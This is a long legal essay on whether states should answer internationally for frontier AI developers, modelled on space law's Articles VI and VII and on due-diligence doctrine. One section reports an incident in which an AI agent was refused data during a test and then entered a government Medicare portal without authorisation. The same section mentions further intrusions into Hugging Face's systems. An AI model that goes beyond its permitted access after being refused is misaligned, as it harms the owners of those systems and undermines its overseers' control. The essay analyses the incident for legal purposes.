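# Proposals to make states internationally responsible for frontier AI developers

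## What does space law make states answer for?

Proposals to make states internationally responsible for frontier AI developers would change who answers to whom when a private AI company causes harm abroad. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI and Anthropic are examples. Such a company already answers to the courts and regulators of the countries where it works, but its home government answers to other governments for it only in narrow circumstances. Under the proposals, the government would owe other states an account, and perhaps compensation, for what the company did. (In international law a "state" is a country. California is a US state, which is something else.)

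The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each member state responsible for its private space companies and requires it to authorize and supervise them. A 1972 convention adds detailed rules on compensation. Some AI proposals borrow openly from these treaties, and others include some of the same rules without mentioning space.

### The ordinary rule

Space law is an exception to the ordinary rules of state responsibility, which govern what a state owes to others when conduct that counts as its own breaches international law. The standard statement of those rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001 and published with a commentary. Under Article 2, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and the conduct breaches an obligation that binds that state. The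 conduct of private companies is usually not attributable to a state.

Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 settle most questions about companies. Article 4 covers state organs such as ministries, courts, legislatures and police, at every level of government, so the acts of a US state's officials count as acts of the United States. Article 5 adds bodies outside the government that exercise public powers under national law. In the Commission's example, a state is responsible for how a railway company uses its police powers, but not for how it sells tickets. Article 8 covers anyone who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own, as Iran did when Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities decided to prolong the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran.

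Article 8 sets a high standard for attributing private conduct to a state. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had given heavy subsidies and other support to the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. But the Court did not attribute the contras' conduct in general to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. A law that merely permits an activity as part of general regulation, such as by licensing it, does not make that activity an exercise of public authority under Article 5.

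In theory, as the International Law Commission acknowledged, a state could be held responsible for the conduct of every person and corporation linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. International law avoids this in order to confine responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organization, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Anyone who wants to extend the space law model to AI has to explain why those reasons should be overridden. A state can still breach its own duty of due diligence by failing to take reasonable steps against private harm, but it is then responsible for its own omission, not for the company's act.

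These rules are also a default, so states may agree to answer for more. The Commission's commentary allows for a "specific undertaking or guarantee" to that effect, and Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is the leading candidate for such an undertaking.

### Article VI, sentence by sentence

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them on (United Nations, 2002). States are also responsible "for assuring that national activities are carried out in conformity" with the treaty. The activities of private actors "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", though the treaty has no test for which state is the appropriate one. An international organization and its participating member states share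 responsibility for what the organization does in space.

The second sentence raises the fewest difficulties. It imposes two duties, one before an activity begins and one for as long as it lasts. The treaty sets no licensing criteria, so states have had to write their own. In 2025 the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk reported in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* that more and more countries were drafting national space laws, all with some system of authorization ("licenses", "approvals", "permits") and conditions on the safe use of technology.

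Lawyers disagree about the first sentence. Under the attribution reading, all private space conduct that qualifies as a "national activity" counts as the state's own for purposes of responsibility. Von der Dunk calls this "direct and full responsibility" and a departure from general international law. He adds that lawyers now generally take "national activities" to mean activities conducted from a state's territory or by its citizens and companies. Stefan-Michael Wedenig, in McGill's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, likewise sees no need for a separate inquiry into attribution. He argues that a state should answer under Article VI for a software developer on its territory who builds AI specifically for use in space. If he is right, the treaty already covers a few AI developers, but only because they build their products for space.

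The assurance reading emphasizes the second half of the sentence. The company's conduct remains the company's, and the state answers for failing to make sure that the conduct complies with the treaty. The difference appears even within a short reference entry by Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar in *Responsibility in Space Law*, published by the International Institute of Space Law. Sa'id Mosteshar writes flatly that the acts of non-governmental entities are attributed to the state, while Stephan Hobe ties the state's responsibility to its duty to authorize and supervise private activities.

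Jack Wright Nelson, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, sets out a narrower position than Hobe's in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). Curtis Schmeichel argued in 2010 that "national activities" means activities of the nation, so the phrase covers private conduct only where the ordinary rules would already attribute it to the state. Steven Bartz built on this by pointing out that the word "national" does not appear after the first sentence. On their view, a state has only procedural duties towards purely private space activity, to authorize and supervise it, and need not assure that it conforms with the treaty.

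Schmeichel's reading has some support in the treaty, since Article II bars "national appropriation" of outer space and many lawyers take that to mean appropriation by states. But it is hard to reconcile with the words that follow "national activities" in Article VI. They expressly include activities by non-governmental entities, and if they covered only entities already acting for the state, they would add almost nothing to general law. The drafting history is also evidence against his reading. NASA lawyers Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons recorded in 1967 that the article came almost verbatim from a Soviet draft, and that the American delegate accepted it after replacing "bodies corporate" with "entities". Soviet authors Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov later explained that space cooperation was meant to be between states, not between states and "private businessmen", so the state would answer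 for everyone. Nelson reports that the attribution reading also matches state practice. It is the better reading, though he considers both legally arguable.

### What a copied clause would do

Nelson thinks the competing readings mostly lead to the same result. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and a state that fails to notice a violation can be accused of failing to supervise. He also suggests that authorizing and supervising could lead to attribution. This last step is the weakest, because mere permission counts for little under the Commission's Article 5.

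The readings of Article VI give different results when a state supervises a company properly and the company breaks the rules anyway. Suppose an AI treaty banned anyone from training a model above a stated level of computing power, and copied Article VI word for word. A developer then hides a forbidden training run from competent, well-funded inspectors. On the attribution reading, the state has broken the treaty, however good its inspections were. On the assurance reading, the result depends on what "assuring" means. If the state guaranteed compliance, it has broken the treaty, but if it promised only a serious effort, it has not. On Schmeichel and Bartz's view, the ban would not apply to the developer's purely private conduct, and other governments could complain only of poor licensing or supervision. A drafter who wanted the strict result would do better to write one plain sentence on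 attribution than to copy Article VI's disputed wording.

Under the attribution reading, private missions count as national ones, so a company that publicly asserts a legal rule and acts on it may be making law on its government's behalf unless the government objects. The legal scholar M.J. Durkee, quoted in the Völkerrechtsblog essay, calls this "attributed lawmaking". If the same reading applied to AI, a developer's public claim about what international law allows it to do might become evidence of its home state's position.

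Article VI supplies only the first of the Commission's two conditions, attribution. The obligations a state could breach come from the rest of the Outer Space Treaty. They include keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, not testing weapons on the Moon, having due regard for the interests of other states, and complying with international law generally. An AI treaty that copied Article VI but contained few such rules would make states responsible for very little.

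### Liability for damage

Article VII of the treaty and the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (the Liability Convention) deal with international liability, which is a state's duty to compensate for damage. A state can be liable even if it broke no rule. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) lists responsibility and liability as separate principles: states are "responsible" for national space activities and "liable" for damage caused by their space objects.

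Liability falls on the "launching State". The Convention defines this as a state that launches a space object or procures its launching, or a state from whose territory or facility the launch takes place. The Convention has two standards:

| Where the damage happens | Standard | What the claimant state must show |
|---|---|---|
| On the Earth's surface, or to an aircraft in flight | Absolute liability | The damage, and that a space object of the launching state caused it |
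| Elsewhere, to another launching state's space object or to people or property on board | Fault liability | Also that the launching state, or persons for whom it is responsible, were at fault |

A launching state can avoid absolute liability only to the extent that it proves gross negligence or intent to cause damage on the claimant's side, and it loses even that defence if its own activities broke international law. Von der Dunk gives two main reasons for this strictness: victims on the ground might lack the technology to find out what went wrong, and space activities resembled other "ultra-hazardous" ones. Two operators in orbit are on a more equal footing, so one that claims damages must prove the other's fault. The Convention does not define fault, and von der Dunk finds no specific standard of technology that would clear an operator of it.

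Only states can bring claims under the Convention, so an injured person needs a government, ordinarily that of their state of nationality, to take up the case. The government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If a further year of negotiation produces no settlement, either side can require that a three-member Claims Commission be set up. The commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be; otherwise they must consider it in good faith. Compensation should restore the victim to the position they would have been in without the damage.

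### One accident under two bodies of law

A hypothetical case shows how responsibility and liability differ. Halyard, a private company in Ardenia, launches a satellite from Ardenian soil under an Ardenian licence. Years later the satellite falls out of orbit, and a fuel tank destroys a grain warehouse in Belmora. Halyard complied with its licence, and Ardenia's regulator checked on it regularly.

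Under the ordinary rule, Ardenia is not responsible for the accident unless Belmora can show that Ardenia neglected a duty of its own. Halyard's conduct is not attributable to Ardenia, because Halyard is not an organ of the state, exercises no public powers, and received no government instructions on how to run the satellite. Ardenia's foreign minister does not adopt the accident as Ardenia's own act by expressing regret. The warehouse owner can sue Halyard, but she would need to find a court that will hear her case, and Halyard would need to have money left to pay her.

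Space law requires Ardenia to pay for the damage, because Ardenia is a launching state and the damage occurred on the ground. Belmora need not prove that anybody was careless. Halyard owes nothing under the Convention, although Ardenia had every reason to require reimbursement in the licence. Ardenia is liable for the damage, though it may well not be responsible for any breach of law. Even if Halyard's conduct counts as Ardenia's own under Article VI, Belmora would still have to name a treaty rule that the conduct broke, and a mechanical failure in a properly supervised satellite probably breaks none.

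A state can also be responsible without being liable under the Convention. Suppose Halyard tests a weapon on the Moon, which Article IV of the treaty forbids, and causes no damage. No one can claim compensation under the Convention, but Ardenia is still responsible on the attribution reading, and on the narrower readings too if it licensed the test or should have caught it. Other states can demand that the testing stop.

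The state that pays for damage need not be the state that supervises the company, either. If Halyard had launched from a third country, that country would be liable for the damage to the warehouse as a launching state, even if it had never licensed the company. The Convention's definition of a launching state leaves open whether a state "procures" a launch that its company buys, so it is unclear whether Ardenia would also be liable. If the satellite had struck an Ardenian's warehouse in Ardenia, the Convention would not apply, because it excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals.

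### The four elements

Together these texts make up the space model, which has four elements. A proposal for AI may contain all of them or only some.

1. Direct responsibility. The state answers for a developer's conduct without the usual test of attribution. A duty to regulate developers, or to take reasonable care over them, does not amount to this. A duty to assure that developers comply comes close, depending on whether it promises a result or an effort.
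2. Prior authorization. The developer needs the state's permission before it starts. Registration or a report to a regulator is not enough if the developer may go ahead regardless.
3. Continuing supervision. The state must keep checking the activity after authorizing it.
4. Liability for damage. The state itself owes compensation to other states for harm, even where it broke no rule. Fines and private lawsuits against the developer do not meet this element, because they leave the state out. Space law itself uses both absolute and fault liability, so a proposal can include the element and still be much milder than the rule for a fuel tank that lands on a warehouse.

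## What do states already owe each other for the AI companies they host?

Under the ordinary rule, Belmora's only claim over the warehouse was that Ardenia had failed in due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private parties. Today, a country harmed by a foreign AI developer has only the same general claim against the developer's host state. How much proposals to copy the space model would add depends on how far this duty already reaches, and governments disagree about that.

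### The duty to restrain harm from one's territory

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, though not for the minelaying itself. The ruling depended on the Court's inference that Albania knew about the mines, since nobody could have laid them without its knowledge. The Court reasoned that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

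The standard for this duty is due diligence. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes it as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must make its best efforts to prevent harm but does not guarantee that none will occur. For example, a government that licenses a chemical plant, inspects it and orders repairs has met the standard even if the plant later poisons a river across the border. It would fail the standard if it knew of the danger and never sent an inspector.

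Environmental law has the most developed version of the duty. In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice unanimously held that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. Customary law is unwritten law that arises from consistent practice states regard as binding, so it can bind countries that have joined no climate treaty. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, says that the treaties do not displace the customary duty and that states must adopt appropriate rules and measures. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so a state can object to a breach even if others suffer most of the damage.

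The Court also found that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts give great weight to the Court's view of what customary international law requires.

The opinion does not address AI. One can infer that a state that leaves a dangerous AI developer unregulated is in the same legal position as a state that leaves its emitters unregulated, but the inference has two weak points. First, the Court addressed environmental harm, and most of the harm people fear from AI is not environmental. Second, the Court could rely on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and on treaties and standards for judging a government's efforts. There is no comparable consensus about the risks of AI, and there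 are few agreed standards for what a careful government does about them.

### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contain a general duty to license dangerous companies. The Commission adopted them in the same session as its articles on state responsibility, but they apply earlier, before anything has gone wrong. They cover activities that international law permits but that carry a risk of significant harm in another state.

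Article 3 requires the state of origin, where the activity takes place, to take all appropriate measures to prevent such harm or at least minimize the risk of it. According to the commentary, the required care increases with the hazard, so an ultra-hazardous activity calls for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. The commentary also limits the duty to risks that the state knew of or should have known of. The duty still applies when the harm is unlikely but would be disastrous, because Article 2 includes such cases in its definition of risk.

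Article 6 requires prior authorization for every activity within the scope of the articles, for any major change to one, and for activities already under way when the state introduced its licensing scheme. If an operator breaks the terms, the state must act, and where necessary withdraw the authorization. Under Article 7, the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk, under Article 8 it must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply before authorizing the activity. Article 5 calls for suitable monitoring mechanisms, and Article 17 requires the state to give notice of an emergency without delay.

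Two of the four elements of the space model are therefore present: prior authorization and much of continuing supervision. Article 8 also makes a state wait for its neighbours' views before it authorizes an activity, which the Outer Space Treaty does not require before a launch. Direct responsibility is absent, because the state answers only for its own lack of care, and so is liability for damage that occurs despite proper care. The International Law Commission addressed compensation in a later set of principles, and made clear that they do not affect any claim against a state that breaches its duties of prevention.

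The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate customary law. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and no convention has followed. Article 3 probably restates customary law, at least for the environment. It is much harder to show that states regard themselves as legally bound to license every hazardous activity in the way Article 6 describes.

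The larger obstacle for AI is Article 1, which covers only harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". The Commission added these words to exclude the cross-border effects of monetary, economic and social policy. According to its commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. The commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile, which the articles cover because the weapons might explode by accident, not because someone might use them in a war.

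An AI agent that enters a foreign database and copies files is outside Article 1 on any reading, because nothing physical crosses the border and no person, property or part of the environment is damaged. An agent that shut down a hospital's power supply would be a closer case. Any resulting deaths would be physical consequences in the everyday sense, and a lawyer could argue that the Commission meant to exclude only harm caused by policy. The claim would still fail the commentary's stricter test, because the danger comes from what the software does and not from any physical property of the computers that run it. This is an inference, since the Commission was not writing about software. Deleting the words "through their physical consequences" would go most of the way toward making the articles cover AI.

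An earlier working-group draft by the International Law Commission included, in square brackets, activities that carry no recognized risk but cause harm anyway. The final 2001 articles left them out. Under the articles, a state owes nothing if it hosts an activity that nobody had reason to think dangerous and that activity causes harm, whereas a launching state would have to pay for damage its space object caused on the ground.

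### Does the duty reach beyond the environment?

If the duty in the Corfu Channel case is a general one, it should cover harm done through computers, whatever the limits of the 2001 articles. The International Law Commission began to examine the question in 2025, when it took up due diligence as a topic and appointed the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings to lead the work (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025). Her first report, from the spring of 2026, surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards. Mario Oyarzábal, a fellow member, called the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law in his response, *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026).

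The main uncertainty is whether due diligence is only a standard of care attached to particular duties, such as the duty to protect the environment, or part of a free-standing duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. Ridings devoted a lecture to whether the climate opinion had opened the door to the second view, according to the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast from Cambridge. The answer matters for AI because, on the first view, a country harmed by a foreign developer must find a specific obligation that covers the harm, and for many kinds of AI harm there may be none.

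The Commission will not settle this soon. No draft text exists yet, and Ridings has asked states for examples of their practice to use in a second report. The General Assembly's legal committee had the first report on its agenda from 26 October 2026.

Governments already disagree about what states owe each other on the narrower issue of cyberspace. In statements to a UN expert group in 2021, Australia accepted that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to stop it. The United States said it had not found the state practice and legal conviction that would make such due diligence a general obligation. It has accepted a similar UN norm, but that norm is voluntary.

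*Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article in Just Security, applies the duty to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves, such as writing and running code, instead of only answering questions. Its writers are from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, academics and civil-society bodies. They say international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow the development and use of agents on their territory. In their view, the duty protects companies and individuals abroad as well as governments, and covers both malfunctions and misuse. They recommend testing before and after release, systems for detecting failures, limits on what agents can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

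They acknowledge that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while an agent's behaviour may not be foreseeable. They also acknowledge that no central body enforces the rules and that the companies' own human-rights commitments are voluntary. "Arguably" is the right word, given the American position. The recommended measures are also not existing obligations, but a court asked whether a government had been careless would have little else to rely on.

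### Does the right to life already require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), arguing that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. If they are right, existing law already requires part of what AI treaty proposals would require.

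Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, scientific uncertainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. They argue that the principle now extends beyond environmental law, since treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and a trade agreement on food safety contain versions of it. They also argue that it can oblige states to act, whereas a weaker reading would only excuse them for acting. Their best authority is a 2011 opinion in which the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, held that due diligence requires states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

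The argument next applies the principle to human rights law, where committees and courts already hear complaints. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2019 that states must respond with due diligence to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and can breach the right even if nobody dies. It also called for "continuous supervision" of private entities. Companies have no such obligations under the Covenant, so the argument relies on the state's duty to protect people from them.

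In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights said that states must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and require everyone concerned to take practical protective measures. Applied to AI, this would mean prior authorization and continuing supervision, based on the right to life and without any AI treaty. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the regulation should take. They suggest a rule that developers must prove safety before release, but concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to find such a reversal in *Pulp Mills*, a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay.

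The most damaging objection is that the precautionary principle may not apply to AI without a treaty, and much of the evidence for this is in the proponents' own footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized the principle as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that under general international law it applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach in 2019, but for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Treaties on chemicals and food are evidence that states will accept precaution where they negotiate it, but only weak evidence that it applies where they have negotiated nothing.

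Without the principle, the argument has to meet the ordinary tests for the right to life, which human extinction fits badly. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), on police protection of individuals, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate" risk. The Court has been more generous in cases on dangerous activities, but those involved hazards that engineers understood, such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, on the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders in ten to fifteen years, but they do not dwell on the result. The Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because ten to fifteen years gave it time to act.

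Defenders of the argument could reply that expert warnings are now numerous enough to make the threat foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. This reply has some force, and may gain more, but defenders who rely on foreseeability give up the claim that states must act however uncertain the threat is.

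In practice, the forums that were supposed to be the advantage of human rights law are mostly closed to complaints against the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. The United States has joined the Covenant but does not accept individual complaints under it, and it denies that the Covenant protects people outside its territory. It has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The European Court held in 2024 that young Portuguese applicants could not sue other European governments over their emissions, because those governments had no jurisdiction over the applicants.

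Critics of precaution also object on policy grounds. The law professor John McGinnis holds that regulation aimed at existential risk would sacrifice benefits that are certain to guard against harm that is speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good argument for writing a treaty, but it does not show that the obligation already exists.

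### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to find information about public spending on medicines in Australia. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent was refused some data it requested, then entered an older portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare public health scheme. It obtained non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the government believes it did not reach any personal information.

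Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in Australia's Parliament, reports that the intrusion happened on 19 June Australian time and that OpenAI knew of it by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The agency informed Australia's cyber-intelligence service five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and that the company had taken "way too long" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Information Age reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident unacceptable but "relatively minor". OpenAI later apologized, and in November the government accepted a review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents.

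Publicly, Australia treated this as a matter between itself and a company. Suppose it had turned to the United States instead, and that the United States was the right country to ask.

Under due diligence, Australia would first have to identify a right of its own that the intrusion violated. It would have to rely on the general duty from the Corfu Channel case, because the duty to protect the environment does not help and the 2001 articles do not apply. Governments disagree about whether entering another state's computers and copying data, without damaging anything, violates its sovereignty, and international law contains no general ban on spying. Australia's own 2021 statement also weakens its claim, because it refers to internationally wrongful acts coming from a state's territory. Strictly speaking, only states and international organizations commit such acts, not companies like OpenAI.

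The next difficulty is showing that the United States knew about the intrusion. Even OpenAI did not notice it until August, when there was nothing left to stop, and the public record does not show that the US government knew sooner. Australia would therefore have to argue that the government should have foreseen it. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, proposes an objective test under which a state that deploys AI in cyber operations should answer for consequences that were reasonably foreseeable at the time, whatever it intended. He is writing about AI that states themselves deploy, but the test would suit a regulator too. In June the United States could plausibly have said that it did not see the intrusion coming. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by autumn OpenAI had notified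 dozens of outside parties about its models' unwanted activity. The government would have a much weaker excuse if it did nothing before the next intrusion.

The next question is whether the United States took enough care. Australia could point out that the federal government had revoked its 2023 executive order on AI safety and required no permission for tests like this one. The United States could answer that a 2025 California law, which counts as an American measure, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A tribunal would struggle to decide between them because there is no agreed standard for agents being tested.

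The delay in reporting is the most natural grievance, but the duty of due diligence hardly covers it. The 29-day delay, from 12 August to 10 September, was OpenAI's, and it becomes an American breach only if the United States had a duty to make its companies report. The closest thing to such a duty, Article 17 of the 2001 articles, is unavailable for the reasons already given. Even a successful claim would bring little beyond deletion of the copied data, assurances about the future and an official acknowledgement. Australia would have to pursue it through diplomacy because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Australia probably had no good claim over the June intrusion, but it would have a better one if a similar intrusion happened again.

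If both countries had joined an AI treaty with a clause copied from Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, OpenAI's test would count as American conduct on the attribution reading, regardless of what the US government knew or how careful it had been. It would not help that nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion, because the law of state responsibility requires intent only if the broken rule does. By contrast, intent is a serious problem for Australian prosecutors. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an agent cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor must prove them against the person or company that deployed it.

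Australia would still need to show that the United States had broken a rule. If the treaty forbade developers to let their systems enter other states' computers without permission, the United States would have been in breach from 19 June. If it did not, Australia would again have to argue about sovereignty and spying, and its only advantage would be that the intruder now counted as a state.

Australia's easiest claim would be that the United States breached its duties of authorization and continuing supervision. If the United States had let OpenAI run such tests without a permit or oversight, it would have broken the treaty before the agent did anything, and Australia would not have to prove harm, knowledge or a violation of its sovereignty. This holds on every reading of the clause, including the narrow one that Schmeichel and Bartz prefer. The remedy would be for the United States to start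 licensing and supervising. A government worried about the next intrusion may value that more than an apology.

The Liability Convention provides compensation for death, injury, damage to health, and loss of or damage to property. Australia would probably have received no compensation under an AI treaty that copied that list, even with absolute liability, because the agent took statistics and file names but damaged nothing.

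## Who has proposed space law as a model for AI, and what did they borrow?

Australia's imagined claim over the Medicare portal relied on an AI treaty with a clause copied from Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Real proposals have borrowed less from space law. An early recommendation of that treaty as a model for AI cites it as proof that rival governments can agree, but does not discuss Article VI. Later writers who want governments to answer for AI companies took their rules from treaties on narcotics, endangered species and arms control. A 2025 proposal about hackers comes closest to applying the space rules in detail to another field, but it does not mention AI.

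### A short treaty between rivals

Verity Harding, who has been global head of policy at Google DeepMind, made an early recommendation to use the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI in *Lessons from history* (2020), a post for the Bennett Institute at Cambridge. She pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the treaty during the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. She saw similar conditions around AI: a potentially enormous advance, uncertainty about when and how it would come, and tension between great powers. She therefore thought people in AI were too quick to dismiss a global agreement, even one on general principles. She also considered the treaty's brevity a strength, because the negotiators settled what they could and so had a legal foundation in place by the time of the Moon landing.

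Harding took none of the four elements of the space model. She wrote that the treaty does not account for private companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin, because its drafters never expected anyone but governments to have the money for space exploration. The treaty does have little on commerce, such as buying and selling assets in space. But Harding overlooked Article VI, which expressly covers non-governmental entities and is the provision that matters most for an industry run by companies. AT&T had already paid NASA to launch a satellite for it in 1962, before the treaty existed.

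Her mistake does point to a weakness in the comparison. Private space activity was rare in 1967, so the US government gave up little by agreeing to answer for it. It would give up far more by doing the same for AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Simon Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore, reports that by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Chesterman suspects that the most important divide in AI is between public and private power. If he is right, a deal between two governments about their own rockets is weak evidence that governments will take responsibility for companies they struggle to regulate at home.

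Harding's *AI needs you* (2024) has a chapter on the treaty, as well as chapters on IVF and the internet. In her summary for Next Big Idea Club, *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, she draws the same lesson as the post, that compromise was possible even under the threat of nuclear war. Chesterman reviewed the book alongside two other books on the history of technology and found that none of the three gives international law the leading role in regulating AI.

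In its report on the 2020 post, Quartz credited the Outer Space Treaty with being more specific than the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The principles state in general terms that AI should benefit people and the planet, while the treaty forbids military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies. A clause like Article VI has little effect without such prohibitions.

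Zia Khan, who led work on technology and innovation at the Rockefeller Foundation, told Quartz that he wanted governments to create a rule-making body as well as an initial text. He expected that governments would get some rules wrong and that others would become outdated, and a text alone would give them no way to correct either. He also thought the comparison with the 1960s was limited, since businesses were already using algorithms everywhere.

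The history of space law supports Khan. Any member of the Outer Space Treaty can propose an amendment, but an amendment binds only the members that accept it. The members have never adopted one. They filled the gaps with further treaties instead, but this stopped working with the last UN space treaty, the 1979 Moon Agreement, which the United States, Russia and China did not join. No body has the authority to settle what "national activities" means, so lawyers still argue about it. Such questions would arise much sooner under an AI treaty, because AI changes faster than rockets did.

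### Licences from the wildlife and drug treaties

Stephan Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a treaty on AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival. He wrote the article, which is still a draft, while a fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. He compared eleven treaties to find features worth copying, and separately compared ways to hold states and companies to account. Neither comparison includes the Outer Space Treaty or the Liability Convention. He does not explain the omission. His criteria do not require it, because he was looking for treaties on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and a rocket that launches satellites can also carry warheads.

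Llerena nonetheless arrived at two of the four elements. He based prior authorization on CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, which requires each member to have a scientific authority that judges whether a trade would harm a species and a management authority that grants permits. Under his proposal, each state would ban certain high-risk AI by default and allow its training or release only under a licence. The scientific authority would assess the likely harm, and the management authority would then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. He notes that a US ban on releasing models without a licence could face a First Amendment challenge. He cites *Bernstein*, a 1999 appeals court decision about free speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion.

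Llerena bases his proposal for continuing supervision mostly on the UN drug conventions. The 1971 convention on psychotropic substances requires states to inspect manufacturers, traders and distributors, and the other conventions also require records and regular reports. Under Llerena's proposal, companies would keep records of their most capable models and advanced chips, and states would report every year to a new international organization. A permanent international staff would carry out inspections. Space law has no such staff because it leaves supervision to each state.

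Llerena came closest to direct responsibility in his passages on enforcement, where he wanted a court or other authority to be able to sanction a state for "a failure to control private entities" under its jurisdiction. The sanction would be for the state's own failure, and the company's conduct would not be attributed to the state. Whether a state could be sanctioned if its competent inspectors missed a hidden training run depends on how one reads "failure to control". Lawyers have the same difficulty with "assuring" in Article VI. The fourth element is missing, because no state would owe another compensation. Companies would instead answer for damage under national civil and criminal law, and would have to report it to their governments.

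Llerena also gives a reason to be careful about copying the space treaties unchanged. He relies on a review of 82 studies that found most treaties failed to produce their intended effects, except for treaties on trade and finance and those with enforcement mechanisms. He admits that the review may have missed studies and that the effects of trade treaties are easier to measure, but he still concludes that an AI treaty needs binding dispute settlement that one party can start and the other cannot evade. The Liability Convention does not provide this, because its Claims Commission can bind only governments that have agreed to be bound.

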